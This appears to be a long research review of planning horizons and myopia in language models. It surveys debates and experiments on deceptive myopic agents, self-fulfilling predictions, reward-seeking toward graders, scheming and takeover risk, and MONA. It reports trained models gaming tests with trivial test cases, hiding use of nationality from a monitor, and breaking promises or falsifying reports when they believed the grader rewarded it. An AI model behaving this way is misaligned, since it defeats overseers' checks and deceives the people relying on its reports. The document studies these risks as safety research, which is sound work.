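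TurnTrout, also in the comments, illustrated the law with a trip to a shop. If either of two roads might be closed, someone who always reaches the shop must have a plan that depends on which road is closed. A complicated plan for changing the world would have to respond to many more obstacles, possibly including the designers' attempts to shut the AI down.

Hubinger accepted this law but replied that Yudkowsky had misunderstood what myopia meant here. He said that describing such an agent should be one of the easiest parts of the plan. He wrote that any competitive myopic agent would have to fully understand how to do long-term reasoning. But he claimed that the agent would use this reasoning only to produce the right output, not to bring about a particular future, and so would never have a motive to deceive anyone.

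The commenter dxu, arguing for Yudkowsky's view, gave the best reply to this. Deception is a strategy that good planners find, so an agent that accurately imitates a powerful planner will copy its deception. An agent that imitates it too poorly to deceive will probably also plan too poorly to be useful. Hubinger answered that the agent could imitate a process that isn't deceptive. The imitation would be needed because a process such as HCH is far too inefficient to run directly. dxu responded that this assumes there is a process that is both powerful and honest, and finding one may be as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

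Other critics doubted that training would produce the agent Hubinger described. Richard Ngo asked why a system trained to imitate HCH wouldn't acquire HCH's long-term goals, since it has to do the long-term planning anyway. TekhneMakre argued that a system capable of such planning is already very close to one that schemes. Hubinger conceded that training on imitation alone would probably produce the wrong goals. His plan also required tools for checking, early in training and throughout it, that the model was myopic. He cited LCDT, a decision theory in which an agent assumes that its actions cannot influence any other agent, to show that a myopic agent was at least possible. The commenter Joe Collman expected an agent that assumes this to be too broken to do anything useful.

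Both sides expected a useful myopic system to plan, so finding that language models plan doesn't refute either of them. They disagree about whether a system can keep using powerful long-range reasoning for a short-range objective. The network in Leela Chess Zero does this on a small scale when it looks several moves ahead to choose one move. But it reasons only about a chessboard, not about the people who could switch it off, so it can't show whether a system that understood its own situation would do the same. Hubinger's distinction is coherent, and nobody in the exchange showed that a myopic agent of this kind is impossible, but by his own account ordinary training probably wouldn't produce one.

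### When the training text includes the model's own writing

The argument that pretraining rewards accurate prediction and not steering depends on the assumption that a model's outputs don't affect its training text. That assumption becomes less true as people publish more text written by language models and developers train new models on it. In *Bridging Predictive Minds*, Kulveit compares language models with active inference systems, which predict their surroundings and also act on them. He concludes that language models fit the theory except for lacking a tight feedback loop between acting and perceiving the effects, and he gives reasons why that loop may close. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* compares GPT to a listener who learns about the world only by overhearing conversations, which increasingly contain the listener's own words.

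Training on model-written text does not by itself reward steering. Suppose a model writes a million passages, 70% starting with the word A and 30% with the word B, and developers train its successor on them. The text is fixed, so the successor's best prediction for the first word is again about 70/30. Training would reward a bias towards B only if the algorithm credited the choice of first word for lower losses on later words, as reinforcement learning can.

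The text can still drift without any model trying to change it. Suppose people publish every passage containing B but only half of those containing A, because those are harder to write and more often come out muddled. If each new model is trained only on the published passages from the last one, A's share falls from 70% to 54%, then to 37% and then to 23%. *Training goals for large language models* describes a simpler loop. If developers repeatedly have a model predict a number and then train it on that number plus one, the predictions keep rising, even though the model has no goal for them.

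A model that understands that its predictions can change outcomes raises a different problem. Suppose people ask a model to predict a share price and trade on its answer. If it predicts a fall, they sell, and the price falls. Hubinger and colleagues, who give this example, point out that historical training data contain no cases in which the model's own prediction changed the outcome, and none in which it should have but didn't. Training therefore neither rewards nor penalises the model for taking its influence into account, so its behaviour depends on how it generalises.

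Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a prediction a fixed point if it still matches the predictor's beliefs after it has been made. A question can have several fixed points. Rubi and Johannes imagine that announcing an 80% chance of an event would make the chance 80%, while announcing 30% would make it 30%. The average loss is 0.50 for the first announcement and 0.61 for the second. An honest reporter would have no preference between them, but a system that maximised its score would announce 80%, even if people would be better off with a 30% chance. Value myopia would not prevent this, since the gain comes on the present prediction. Hubinger and colleagues worry about systems choosing predictions this way, since the most predictable worlds are not generally good ones for people.

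Developers can avoid rewarding self-fulfilling predictions in training by keeping each prediction secret until its outcome is known. *Can't we avoid this just by being careful about credit assignment?* objects that a superintelligent model could deduce that such predictions exist without ever having encountered one.

Models that recognise their own writing could influence the text in another way. Some users of pretrained models report that a model detects when it is continuing machine-written text, because such text gradually drifts away from human writing. Others have doubted this and asked for examples. If the training data included a lot of model-written text, recognising it would help a model predict it, just as recognising a human author does.

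*Training goals for large language models* explains how this could become dangerous. Suppose a certain text could hack the training process and make itself the only training example. A model might reason that its earlier copies think as it does, so if it predicts that text, they probably did too, and the prediction will be correct. Even a model that cared only about its immediate loss could reason this way. As a safeguard, the essay suggests arranging models in order and training each one only on text from earlier models. The first would be trained only on human writing, so it would have no earlier copies to cooperate with.

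Such cooperation would seem to require a model to know a lot about itself, and *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) suggests that current models know little. It asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations of behaviours such as giving in to pressure or misusing a tool. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.04, or 0.24 when the models could see the exact test items. When the question was about capable AI agents in general, the answers predicted the models' own behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. The most advanced models showed no clear advantage in knowledge specific to themselves.

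This is somewhat reassuring, but the experiment tested whether models could predict their own behaviour, not whether they could recognise their own text. A general understanding of AI systems might also be enough for a model to cooperate with similar systems.

### Telling a plan for a sentence from a lasting goal

Behaviour alone can't show whether a model has a goal, because different goals can produce the same actions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore examined a language model's activations as it moved through a grid towards a target square. Probes of these activations recovered plans for several moves and a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the target. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. However, the task supplied the target, so finding it in the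 activations doesn't show that the model would pursue anything once the task was over.

A lasting goal should influence a model's choices in many unrelated contexts. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changes one line of verse. If a model had a lasting goal of avoiding shutdown, suppressing its representation of that goal should make it do less to avoid shutdown when it advises an engineer, writes code and answers questions about its replacement.

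Researchers have found internal features with effects nearly this broad. Marks and colleagues describe a study of versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour had made the model misbehave more generally. Strengthening a single "toxic persona" feature increased the misbehaviour, and weakening the feature reduced it. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. This looks like a character trait that persists across contexts. It would be evidence of a goal if the model also adjusted its actions to bring about a particular outcome, as the shopper does when a road is closed.

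Researchers could look for such adjustment with a version of the A and B example. They would measure how far a model favours B when B leads to easy text, then change the passages so that A does. An accurate predictor would follow the true frequencies both times. If the model's bias moved from B to A, that would suggest it was steering towards easy text, whereas a bias that stayed with B could be habit. Suppressing the model's representation of the later text would show whether that representation caused the bias. Researchers could also run the test on the same model before and after reinforcement learning, inside and outside the assistant's turn. This would help show whether the bias came from the network's original training or from the character that developers added later.

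## How do fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change how far ahead a model looks?

In pretraining, a model's outputs never change the text that follows, so training does not favour an output for what it leads to. When developers train a model on answers it has written itself, the opening of an answer affects both the rest of the answer and the reward. Training then strengthens openings that lead to highly rewarded endings, which is a form of steering. This steering can extend to the end of an episode, whether that is one short reply or a task lasting hours. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model no direct incentive to influence anything after the episode ends, but some training setups do, and a model could also acquire longer-term goals from how it generalises.

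### Credit for a whole answer

Fine-tuning a model on answers that people wrote does not reward steering, because the model is still predicting fixed text under teacher forcing. Fine-tuning can reward steering when the model's own outputs help determine what it learns from.

Suppose a model begins half its answers to maths problems by setting up an equation and half by guessing a number. The answers that begin with an equation are correct 80% of the time, and those that begin with a guess 30% of the time. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, so the average is 0.55. Policy-gradient methods change the probability of each token in proportion to the return that followed it, usually after subtracting an average return. They therefore push the probability of the equation openings up with an average strength of 0.25 and that of the guesses down by the same amount. Training strengthens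 the equation openings because of the correct answers that tend to follow them, even though the opening words earn no points themselves.

Filtering can have a similar effect without reinforcement learning. Suppose a model begins half its answers with an equation and half with a guess, and developers fine-tune it on only the correct answers. If they keep 40 equation answers and 15 guess answers out of every 100, the share that begin with an equation rises from 50% to 73%. A second round raises it to 88%. Each round trains the model on ordinary next-token prediction, but the developers chose the training text by whether the whole answer was correct.

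Neither method requires the model to foresee how its answer will end. The model may just learn a habit, such as starting with an equation. But habits may fail on unfamiliar problems, where a model that can work out where an opening leads has an advantage, so on-policy training also gives some incentive to plan. Success in training doesn't show whether a model has learned a habit or learned to plan.

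The foresight may also exist before reinforcement learning. One researcher suggested that this training mostly teaches a pretrained model to use the predictions it already makes about later text in whatever way raises reward. For example, a pretrained model might already recognise that a solution is likely to lead to a mistake, and reinforcement learning could teach it to avoid such solutions. This would change what the model uses its foresight for without making it look further ahead.

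### From one reply to a long task

*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of an episode. Every token in the episode then has the same return, so the first token of a 300-token reply receives as much credit as the last. The same is true when an agent writes 300,000 tokens to complete a coding task. If developers instead used a discount factor of 0.99 per token, the first token of the short reply would receive only about 5% of the final reward, and the first token of the coding task would receive practically none.

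Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action, so an episode need not match a conversation. If a model completes a task and then earns a separate reward for finding mistakes in its own work, the review is a separate episode, even if both are in the same transcript. If several agents work in separate transcripts towards one shared reward, all their work is one episode.

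Longer episodes let training assign credit to actions taken further back from the final reward. This does not necessarily lengthen the plans a model holds in its activations, because the reward reinforces a plan written in a file just as readily. Penalising long written reasoning may encourage more internal planning.

The clearest way to measure how reinforcement learning affects planning would be to run the same planning tests on one model before and after training. The planning experiments described earlier do not isolate this effect. Xu and colleagues found a short horizon in a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained with reinforcement learning to reason more decisively, but they compared it with a larger model that had different training. Maar and colleagues had less success steering the base version of Gemma 3 1B, but that model also rhymed poorly. We therefore can't tell from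 these results whether reinforcement learning lengthens latent plans, and the rest of the evidence here is about behaviour.

### How a short-sighted algorithm can favour later rewards

Ordinary policy-gradient training doesn't credit an action for anything that happens after its episode ends. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested how reliably this kind of limit works. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the data it will later receive. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by understanding its users better, or by changing them so that they become easier to predict. A short-sighted algorithm may never discover the benefit of changing its users, in which case Krueger and colleagues call the incentive hidden.

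One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. It receives these rewards:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains the agent half a point now and loses it a full point on the next step. An agent that always defects therefore averages −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. With γ set to zero, the agent should learn to defect, and agents trained with a plain policy-gradient method almost always did.

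Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, population-based training. Many agents learned in parallel, each with γ still at zero, and the outer loop regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. The agents often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. The inner algorithm ignored later rewards, but agents that happened to cooperate did better over time, so the outer loop copied them.

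The same thing happened with a system that only made predictions. It had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best guess for both was zero. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them increased the expected squared error on that step by more than 0.25, but it made the other number easier to predict on the next step by removing its random variation. The system did not learn to do this with ordinary gradient descent, but it often did with population-based training.

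The outer loop's longer view only partly explains the cooperation, because agents still cooperated when the outer loop compared them after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop was also responding to a correlation between an agent's current and earlier actions. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it is probably benefiting from its own earlier cooperation.

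This correlation can mislead Q-learning even without an outer loop. Q-learning estimates the reward for each action. If the agent's previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But the agent tends to repeat its previous action, so it mostly sees defection after defection, which earns −0.5, and cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0. This can make the two estimates nearly equal, which lets cooperation persist. In three of the paper's five runs, the agent kept cooperating around 80% to 90% of the time.

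The Q-learning agents resemble the agent in the button example that refrains because its predecessor is a copy of itself, but they do not understand or reason about copies. A statistical association in the training data is enough to produce their behavior.

Krueger and colleagues mostly prevented the effect by moving the agents between copies of the environment, so that another agent inherited the results of each action. This brought behaviour close to normal in both tests, though cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten agents and very frequent replacement. Moving the agents did not work well in a simulated news service. There, recommenders trained with the outer loop became accurate sooner but also changed their users' interests more. At equal accuracy, they caused more change than ordinary recommenders only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that a system has to be fairly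 capable to exploit this incentive.

The agents in the prisoner's dilemma had a single adjustable parameter, so these experiments show that the effect is possible but don't show how likely it is in a language model. Developers run something like an outer loop when they compare training runs, adjust settings and discard disappointing models. If they judge models by results over many episodes, they could select for behaviour that improves results in later episodes. This selection is much weaker than gradient descent because developers compare far fewer candidates, and it may be too weak to matter.

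### Looking for non-myopic behaviour in language models

One member of the research team later proposed giving the prisoner's dilemma test to language models. The test was designed for learning algorithms, however, and a trained model would first have to be told its goal. If researchers explained the game in a prompt and the model cooperated, it might only be imitating a cooperative character. The researcher preferred to fine-tune the model on the game with γ at zero. If the model still cooperated, it would be giving up the only reward its training offered, and the researcher would treat that as fairly strong evidence that the model was malign.

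Even then, a model might cooperate because it had learned from human text that people in such games often do. The proposer suggested using material far from the training text, such as an invented language, to make imitation less likely. A capable model might also recognise the test, since the original paper is probably in its training data. The proposal included no results.

In 2022, two other researchers looked for steering in InstructGPT, an early family of OpenAI models fine-tuned to follow instructions. They wrote more than 1,000 prompts asking a model to choose with equal probability between two answers, labelled A and B. In the main prompts, one answer was harmless and the other contained abuse or misinformation. Because the labels were neutral, the researchers thought that a model giving the toxic answer's label a lower probability must be anticipating the words after it. Three of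 the four InstructGPT models gave that label a noticeably lower probability, while the original GPT-3 models gave the two labels nearly equal probabilities.

The researchers then realised that this did not show non-myopia, because the toxic answer was already in the prompt, next to its label. A model could have learned to avoid any label beside offensive text, regardless of what it would have to write next. The sample was also less varied than it looks, because the prompts combined about 32 sets of answers with about 25 templates. And most of the InstructGPT models had not gone through reinforcement learning. OpenAI had fine-tuned them on human-written answers and on the model outputs that received the highest rating. Selecting outputs by rating is the same kind of filtering as in the maths example.

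To separate these explanations, the researchers planned to compare prompts that required only a letter with prompts that led the model to repeat the whole answer. If a model avoided the toxic option more strongly when it would have to write that option out, this would suggest that the text it would write later was influencing its choice of letter.

A commenter doubted that even this comparison would work. Suppose a prompt says that an AI assistant never says anything offensive. A model that simply predicts the next token well will avoid the letter leading to the toxic answer, because an inoffensive assistant would avoid it. Developers could fine-tune a second model to do the same without the prompt, and reinforcement learning could produce the same behaviour in a third. The commenter argued that all three should count as myopic or none should. The researchers replied that the behaviour is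 better evidence of non-myopia if the model has no such prompt and was trained on whole answers. But then much of the evidence comes from knowing how the model was trained, not from the test. The coin-flip experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is ambiguous in a similar way.

Another critic questioned whether foresight within a sentence matters for safety at all. Beam search, in which software compares several possible continuations before choosing one, makes word choice much less short-sighted. But it is hard to believe that it would make a model more likely to deceive its developers.

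### How goals could reach beyond the episode

None of these tests found a language model sacrificing reward in one episode for reward in another. But training rewards only behaviour, so a model could still learn a goal that fits the training episodes but extends beyond them. Carlsmith argues that this is more likely when developers train models to pursue long-term goals, either through long episodes or through short ones that reward long-term thinking.

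Some developers already want models to consider consequences far outside the episode. Carlsmith gives the example of using short conversations with users to train a model to be harmless. The developers want it to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb will not go off for ten years. They may not be aiming for any particular future, but there are many they want the model to avoid causing, such as one in which the drinking water is poisoned a century from now.

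A reward can also depend on a forecast. Suppose a model chooses new features for an app, and a manager scores each one by estimating how many users it will attract over the next year. The model receives its score immediately, but the best way to earn a high score may be to make the same estimate and choose features based on it. The model could end up trying to increase the number of users over the long term, even though it was trained only on immediate rewards. It could also learn only to impress the manager, and these two goals would look the same in training as long as the manager's estimates were good.

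A long-term goal may also be simpler to learn. In the gold-coin example, the goal of collecting coins over all time doesn't need a ten-minute limit. But simplicity in English is only a rough guide to what is simple for a neural network.

Hubinger has described a way in which training might favour a longer horizon. A model might, for example, want only blue stamps while its training rewards stamps of any colour. If it is myopic, it ignores the other colours and earns less reward. If a small change made it care about the future, and it understood how training worked, it would collect every colour to keep training from changing its goal. This would raise its immediate reward, so gradient descent would reinforce the change. Training could instead correct the goal, so the argument assumes that lengthening the horizon is easier. It also assumes that the model understands its situation well enough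 to start deceiving as soon as it cares about the future.

A model that aims only for a good reward on one episode could still end up with a long-term goal if it treats reward as a number in a database. Carlsmith points out that such a model might have a reason to hold on to power indefinitely, to make sure nobody ever edits the number. He therefore advises caution about training methods that change the rewards for earlier episodes.

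One researcher is more sceptical because every reward depends on what an AI did during some limited period, T. Training should make a model want to seek power secretly only if doing so leads to reward within T, which is currently short. A critic answered that people plan further ahead than the period covered by any reward they have experienced. For example, a ten-year-old can have a 30-year career plan. However, the critic was describing a future kind of AI that learns more like a brain, and made weaker claims about today's language models. Another commenter expected T to grow to a year or even ten years, because many valuable tasks take that long.

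The sceptic accepted that long-term desires could arise by accident, but thought this supported "might happen" rather than "this is doomed". That seems right for current language models. Training rewards a model only over a limited period, so it does not directly reward longer-term goals, but the model's goals could still extend beyond that period.

### Reinforcement learning and the wish to please the grader

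Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to aim at whatever its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, measured how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt suggested that the grader rewarded even ones, and a late training checkpoint answered 4.

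Models can treat such claims in a prompt as suspect, so Højmark and colleagues used fine-tuning to instill the beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks in which graders preferred list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred ordinary loops. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed these preferences. The grader gap is the rate at which the first copy uses list comprehensions minus the rate for the second. If the rates were 80% and 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap near zero, and one that followed the other authority instead of the graders would have a negative gap.

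They applied this test to several checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during the run. When the documents described conflicts between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the gaps stayed near zero. The change was therefore specific to the grader, not a general increase in obedience.

The effect extended to honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but it could not complete its task without that tool. Whether the late checkpoint kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or task completion, while the early checkpoint's behaviour depended on this much less. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

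Højmark and colleagues checked their measure on models that other researchers had deliberately trained to reward-hack, meaning to get high reward through behaviour the designers did not want. This training raised the grader gap from 33 to 86 points in the open model gpt-oss-120b, but raised it much less in Kimi K2.5, which seemed to have learned reward hacking less thoroughly.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning made one model more sensitive to its grader, but weaker evidence about how far ahead the model looked. The grader gives its verdict at the end of the episode, so a model with per-episode value myopia would have good reason to seek a favorable one. A model with longer-term goals might seek the same verdict to avoid being modified. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking broadly enough to include both cases.

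### How far a reward-seeking model would look

The difference matters because the horizon of a reward-seeking model depends on exactly what it wants. Redwood Research uses the term fitness-seekers for models that want to do well in the selection that training performs, or want something closely tied to it. The table compares three such goals with scheming:

| What the model wants | How far ahead it has reason to look |
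|---|---|
| High reward on the episode | To the end of the episode |
| High return on the current action | To the last reward that counts towards that action |
| Influence over the AI that developers deploy | Through deployment |
| A long-term goal, with good behaviour as cover | Indefinitely |

When a single reward comes at the end of the episode, models with either of the first two goals behave identically. They could behave differently if different actions receive different credit, as they do under MONA. A model that cares only about its current action would find it harder to coordinate its current and later actions toward a takeover, though Redwood Research does not consider this a strong safeguard.

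Redwood Research also gives a reason to expect fitness-seekers instead of schemers. A schemer has to keep reasoning that good behaviour now will serve its real goal later. If that reasoning never changes the model's behaviour in training, it brings no extra reward and may disappear, leaving a model that aims only to do well.

A model that seeks reward only within its current episode could still be dangerous if it thought the episode was long enough. A model rewarded after building a single training environment has little chance of taking over the world before the reward arrives. But a takeover could become a practical way to secure its reward if it regarded its entire deployment as one episode.

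Developers could also lengthen the horizon by accident when they try to remove reward-seeking. A model that cares only about the current episode may cheat openly, because it does not mind being caught later. If developers discard every model they catch, the remaining models may include some that behave well because they want to be deployed. The developers would then be selecting models for giving up immediate rewards, as the outer loop does in the prisoner's dilemma. Redwood Research sees this as a central risk, though careful developers could reduce it by investigating why a model's behaviour improved.

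A model's short horizon might also not last through deployment. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers a model that wants high reward and then discovers that nobody is calculating rewards any more. It might act as if it were still in training, fall back on other motives or reconsider what it wants. If even one copy adopted an ambitious long-term goal, it could spread that goal to others through shared notes or memory files. A copy that wants something short-term, such as immediate high reward, has much less reason to recruit other copies or preserve its goal. Redwood Research acknowledges that this analysis is speculative.

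### Would longer tasks produce power-seeking?

*Power seeking agents will likely be developed*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, makes the stronger prediction that pretraining produces largely consequence-blind models and that reinforcement learning gradually turns them into consequentialists, which choose actions for their effects. The change should depend on how much of the computing budget goes to reinforcement learning, how long the tasks are, and how much general problem-solving they require. An action's later effects have little influence on its reward in short tasks, but a general habit of considering consequences becomes more useful when tasks are long and varied.

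The post expects this to happen gradually. Pretraining comes before reinforcement learning and seems to shape models more strongly, and a model can play a decent, helpful character without becoming much worse at maths. Developers may therefore be able to use a fair amount of reinforcement learning before models become dangerous. But the post expects competition to push them past that point, because systems that pursue results are useful for making money and speeding up AI research. It suggests early signs of power-seeking might look harmless, such as an agent starting a job by gaining access to the servers it needs. Such behaviour is weak evidence of power-seeking, though, because any competent agent would do the same.

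The argument that consequentialist models will seek power relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all find power and resources useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences of this idea do not establish a version strong enough to show that AI systems will disempower humanity. If Thorstad is right, longer training episodes could make models give more weight to the results of their actions without making them likely to seek power.

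## Can short-sighted training be useful if the model itself plans ahead?

Myopic training may be useful even if it produces a model that plans. Training can avoid rewarding a reply for making a later one more successful, even if the model looks many words ahead while writing each reply. Developers would then control what training encourages without assuming anything about how the model thinks. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2020 about how much this improves safety and how much it reduces the model's abilities.

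### Approval in place of results

In 2014, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which take whichever action their overseer would most approve of. To train one, developers can set the discount factor to zero and have the overseer score each action by how useful it seems for the task. An agent building a bridge could score well for ordering steel, since the overseer understands what the steel is for. The foresight comes from the overseer, so training does not need to trace the finished bridge back to the steel order and reward it.

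Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that approval-based training has large drawbacks and little benefit. Suppose an agent sends an email. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the supervisor can wait for the reply before giving a reward, and the algorithm will pass that reward back to the email. With approval-based training, the supervisor has to judge the email straight away. The developers of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, only had to write a rule for recognising a win. Ngo thought AlphaGo would have taken years or decades longer if they had needed to understand the merit of every move before training the program to make it.

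Ngo's second objection was that approval can create the same incentives as reward. Let M(s, a) be the supervisor's approval of action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. An ordinary, far-sighted agent would rank its actions in exactly the same way if it received the reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available next. For example, suppose that an action has an approval of 8, the best next action has an approval of 10, and γ is 0.9. The equivalent reward is 8 − 9 = −1, and a far-sighted agent values the action at −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, the same as the approval. If long-range planning helps one of these agents to choose well, it helps the other too. Ngo concluded that myopic training has no inherent tendency to prevent long-term plans.

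Another participant thought this argument proved too much. Even random approval scores have an equivalent reward function, but an agent that followed them would have no particular tendency to seek power. The equivalence shows that approval can be as dangerous as reward, but the danger in practice depends on how the supervisor determines the scores.

Rohin Shah, who defended approval, accepted much of Ngo's case. He agreed that myopic training probably does not produce myopic cognition, and that approval would be a handicap if people could specify rewards correctly. But he argued that small errors in a reward can give catastrophic behaviour a high score, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. His example was an AI in a boat-racing game that went in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A person scoring its individual actions would not have approved of going in circles.

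A hypothetical cleaning robot shows how an error can spread. The robot earns 1 point for each tile it cleans, but a fault gives it 5 points whenever it stands on a certain tile. If its training adds up reward over a hundred steps, the robot will learn to cross the room and stay on that tile. If its training counts only the immediate score, the robot may learn to stay on the tile once it arrives, but it has no reason to cross the room to get there.

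Ngo replied that the supervisor's judgement could be wrong. A supervisor who mistakenly believed that standing on the tile was valuable would approve of every step towards it, so the robot would still cross the room. He gave the example of an AI that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include pro-AI propaganda. To score the first paragraph, the supervisor has to imagine the rest of the book. If they imagine it in enough detail, the propaganda may persuade them to give the first paragraph a higher score. If they cannot imagine that much detail, the method may prevent this kind of manipulation but fail to teach difficult tasks. For example, a supervisor training an AI to build a rocket would have to recognise the right nuts and bolts months before the launch.

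Shah and Ngo disagreed about whether people can approve of an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought they often can, because people mostly follow learned habits and rules. For example, most people reject killing one patient to save five others with the organs, and he doubted that they reach this view by predicting outcomes. Ngo thought that if an agent could invent new strategies, its supervisor would have little basis for judging them except their consequences. Both were mainly considering supervisors more capable than the agent, such as people working with AI assistants. Shah conceded that a supervisor less capable than the agent would probably have to focus on consequences.

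### Short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed approval-directed training into MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a method that they could test on language models. MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high return from an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps working together, such as disabling a sensor now so that it can cheat later. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action gets a high reward by itself, as when an assistant flatters a user for a better rating.

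A step, in their usage, ends when the agent receives a reward or when its surroundings respond in a way it can react to. At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected return, while purely myopic training counts only the immediate reward. MONA favours the action that maximises

rᵢᴵ + rᵢᴬ

where rᵢᴵ is the immediate reward and rᵢᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without observing what the action leads to.

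Suppose an agent writes tests for a computer program and then, as a second step, writes the program. It receives one score for its tests and another for how well the program passes them:

| First step | Score for tests | Score for program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Trivial tests | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning without discounting optimises the total score, so it favours trivial tests. MONA bases the reward for the first step only on the score for the tests, so it favours thorough ones. The overseer doesn't have to realise that trivial tests are part of a trick, as long as they look slightly worse than thorough tests.

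Farquhar and colleagues express this in terms of control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if influencing that thing can improve the agent's score. In a causal diagram, this requires a path from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in the agent's objective. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state and reward, but with MONA they run only through the action's immediate result, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval. A MONA agent therefore has no incentive to arrange high scores for itself later, but it still has an incentive to make its present action look better to the overseer than it is.

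### Tests, loans and a camera

The first of three experiments used the test-writing task. A version of Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash read a programming problem, wrote ten tests and then wrote a program. A second copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but was not told to check whether they covered the problem. The program's score depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. This score counted ten times as much as the score for the tests. Farquhar and colleagues told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it already solved such problems too well for training to improve it.

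After about 500 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning had taught the model to cheat. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. The same graders scored both models in the same way, and the methods differed only in whether the program's score affected training on the tests. Across ten runs of each method, MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of reliable tests.

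Filan questioned why MONA had worked here. Trivial tests can be correct, so a grader that checked only correctness would have scored them as highly as thorough ones. Lindner, one of the lead researchers, told Filan that the grader probably gave more comprehensive tests somewhat higher scores, even though nobody had asked it to. He thought this made it a reasonable substitute for a human grader, who would find ten identical tests odd. If the scores had been equal, he expected MONA to leave the model's original behavior unchanged, and the model had not tended to write trivial tests. The result therefore depends partly on how the grader scores tests and on how the model behaved before training.

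In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided whether to accept it, seeing only its summary. The researchers invented the applications so that the applicant's nationality always matched the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances matched it only 70% of the time. They wanted decisions that ignored nationality, and a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned it. A decision earned 1 point if it matched the rewarded one and −1 if it didn't, so a model using only the finances would average 0.4.

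The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than is possible without using nationality, and the monitor almost never flagged a problem. When the researchers changed only an applicant's nationality, the model's decisions often changed too. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference to its decisions.

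The third experiment allowed longer plans. In a 4-by-4 grid, an agent has to push a box into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per move, up to 50 moves. The designers want it to push in one box, but it can earn more by using a box to block the camera's view and then pushing in both.

This agent was a simple table of values, so the researchers could choose exactly how many moves ahead it optimised. They based the approval for each move on the reward that a well-behaved agent, which stops after one box, could expect after that move. Blocking the camera doesn't help such an agent, so blocking earned no extra approval. An agent optimising one move ahead learned to push in a single box. The further ahead it optimised, the more starting positions led it to block the camera.

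Farquhar and colleagues then added random noise to the overseer's approval. Very short horizons no longer produced competent behaviour, but somewhat longer ones did while still being too short for the agent to discover the trick. Lindner gave 5 to 15 moves as a rough example of a range that worked, and said the noise did much less harm than he had expected. Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but it blocked the camera less than it did with very noisy approval. Random noise is a mild kind of error, though. Filan pointed out that people's mistakes have structure, and Lindner agreed that a systematic bias could be worse if it favoured the first steps of a hack.

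A fourth experiment failed to test whether MONA prevents multi-step hacks, because ordinary reinforcement learning produced no lasting hack to prevent. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but ended up bidding competitively, as they did with MONA.

### When approval depends on outcomes

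Ngo considered a compromise in which the supervisor watches the whole attempt before approving or disapproving of each action. This would make judging easier, but he warned that it would bring manipulation back. If a series of actions fooled the supervisor about the final result, the supervisor would approve of every action in the series.

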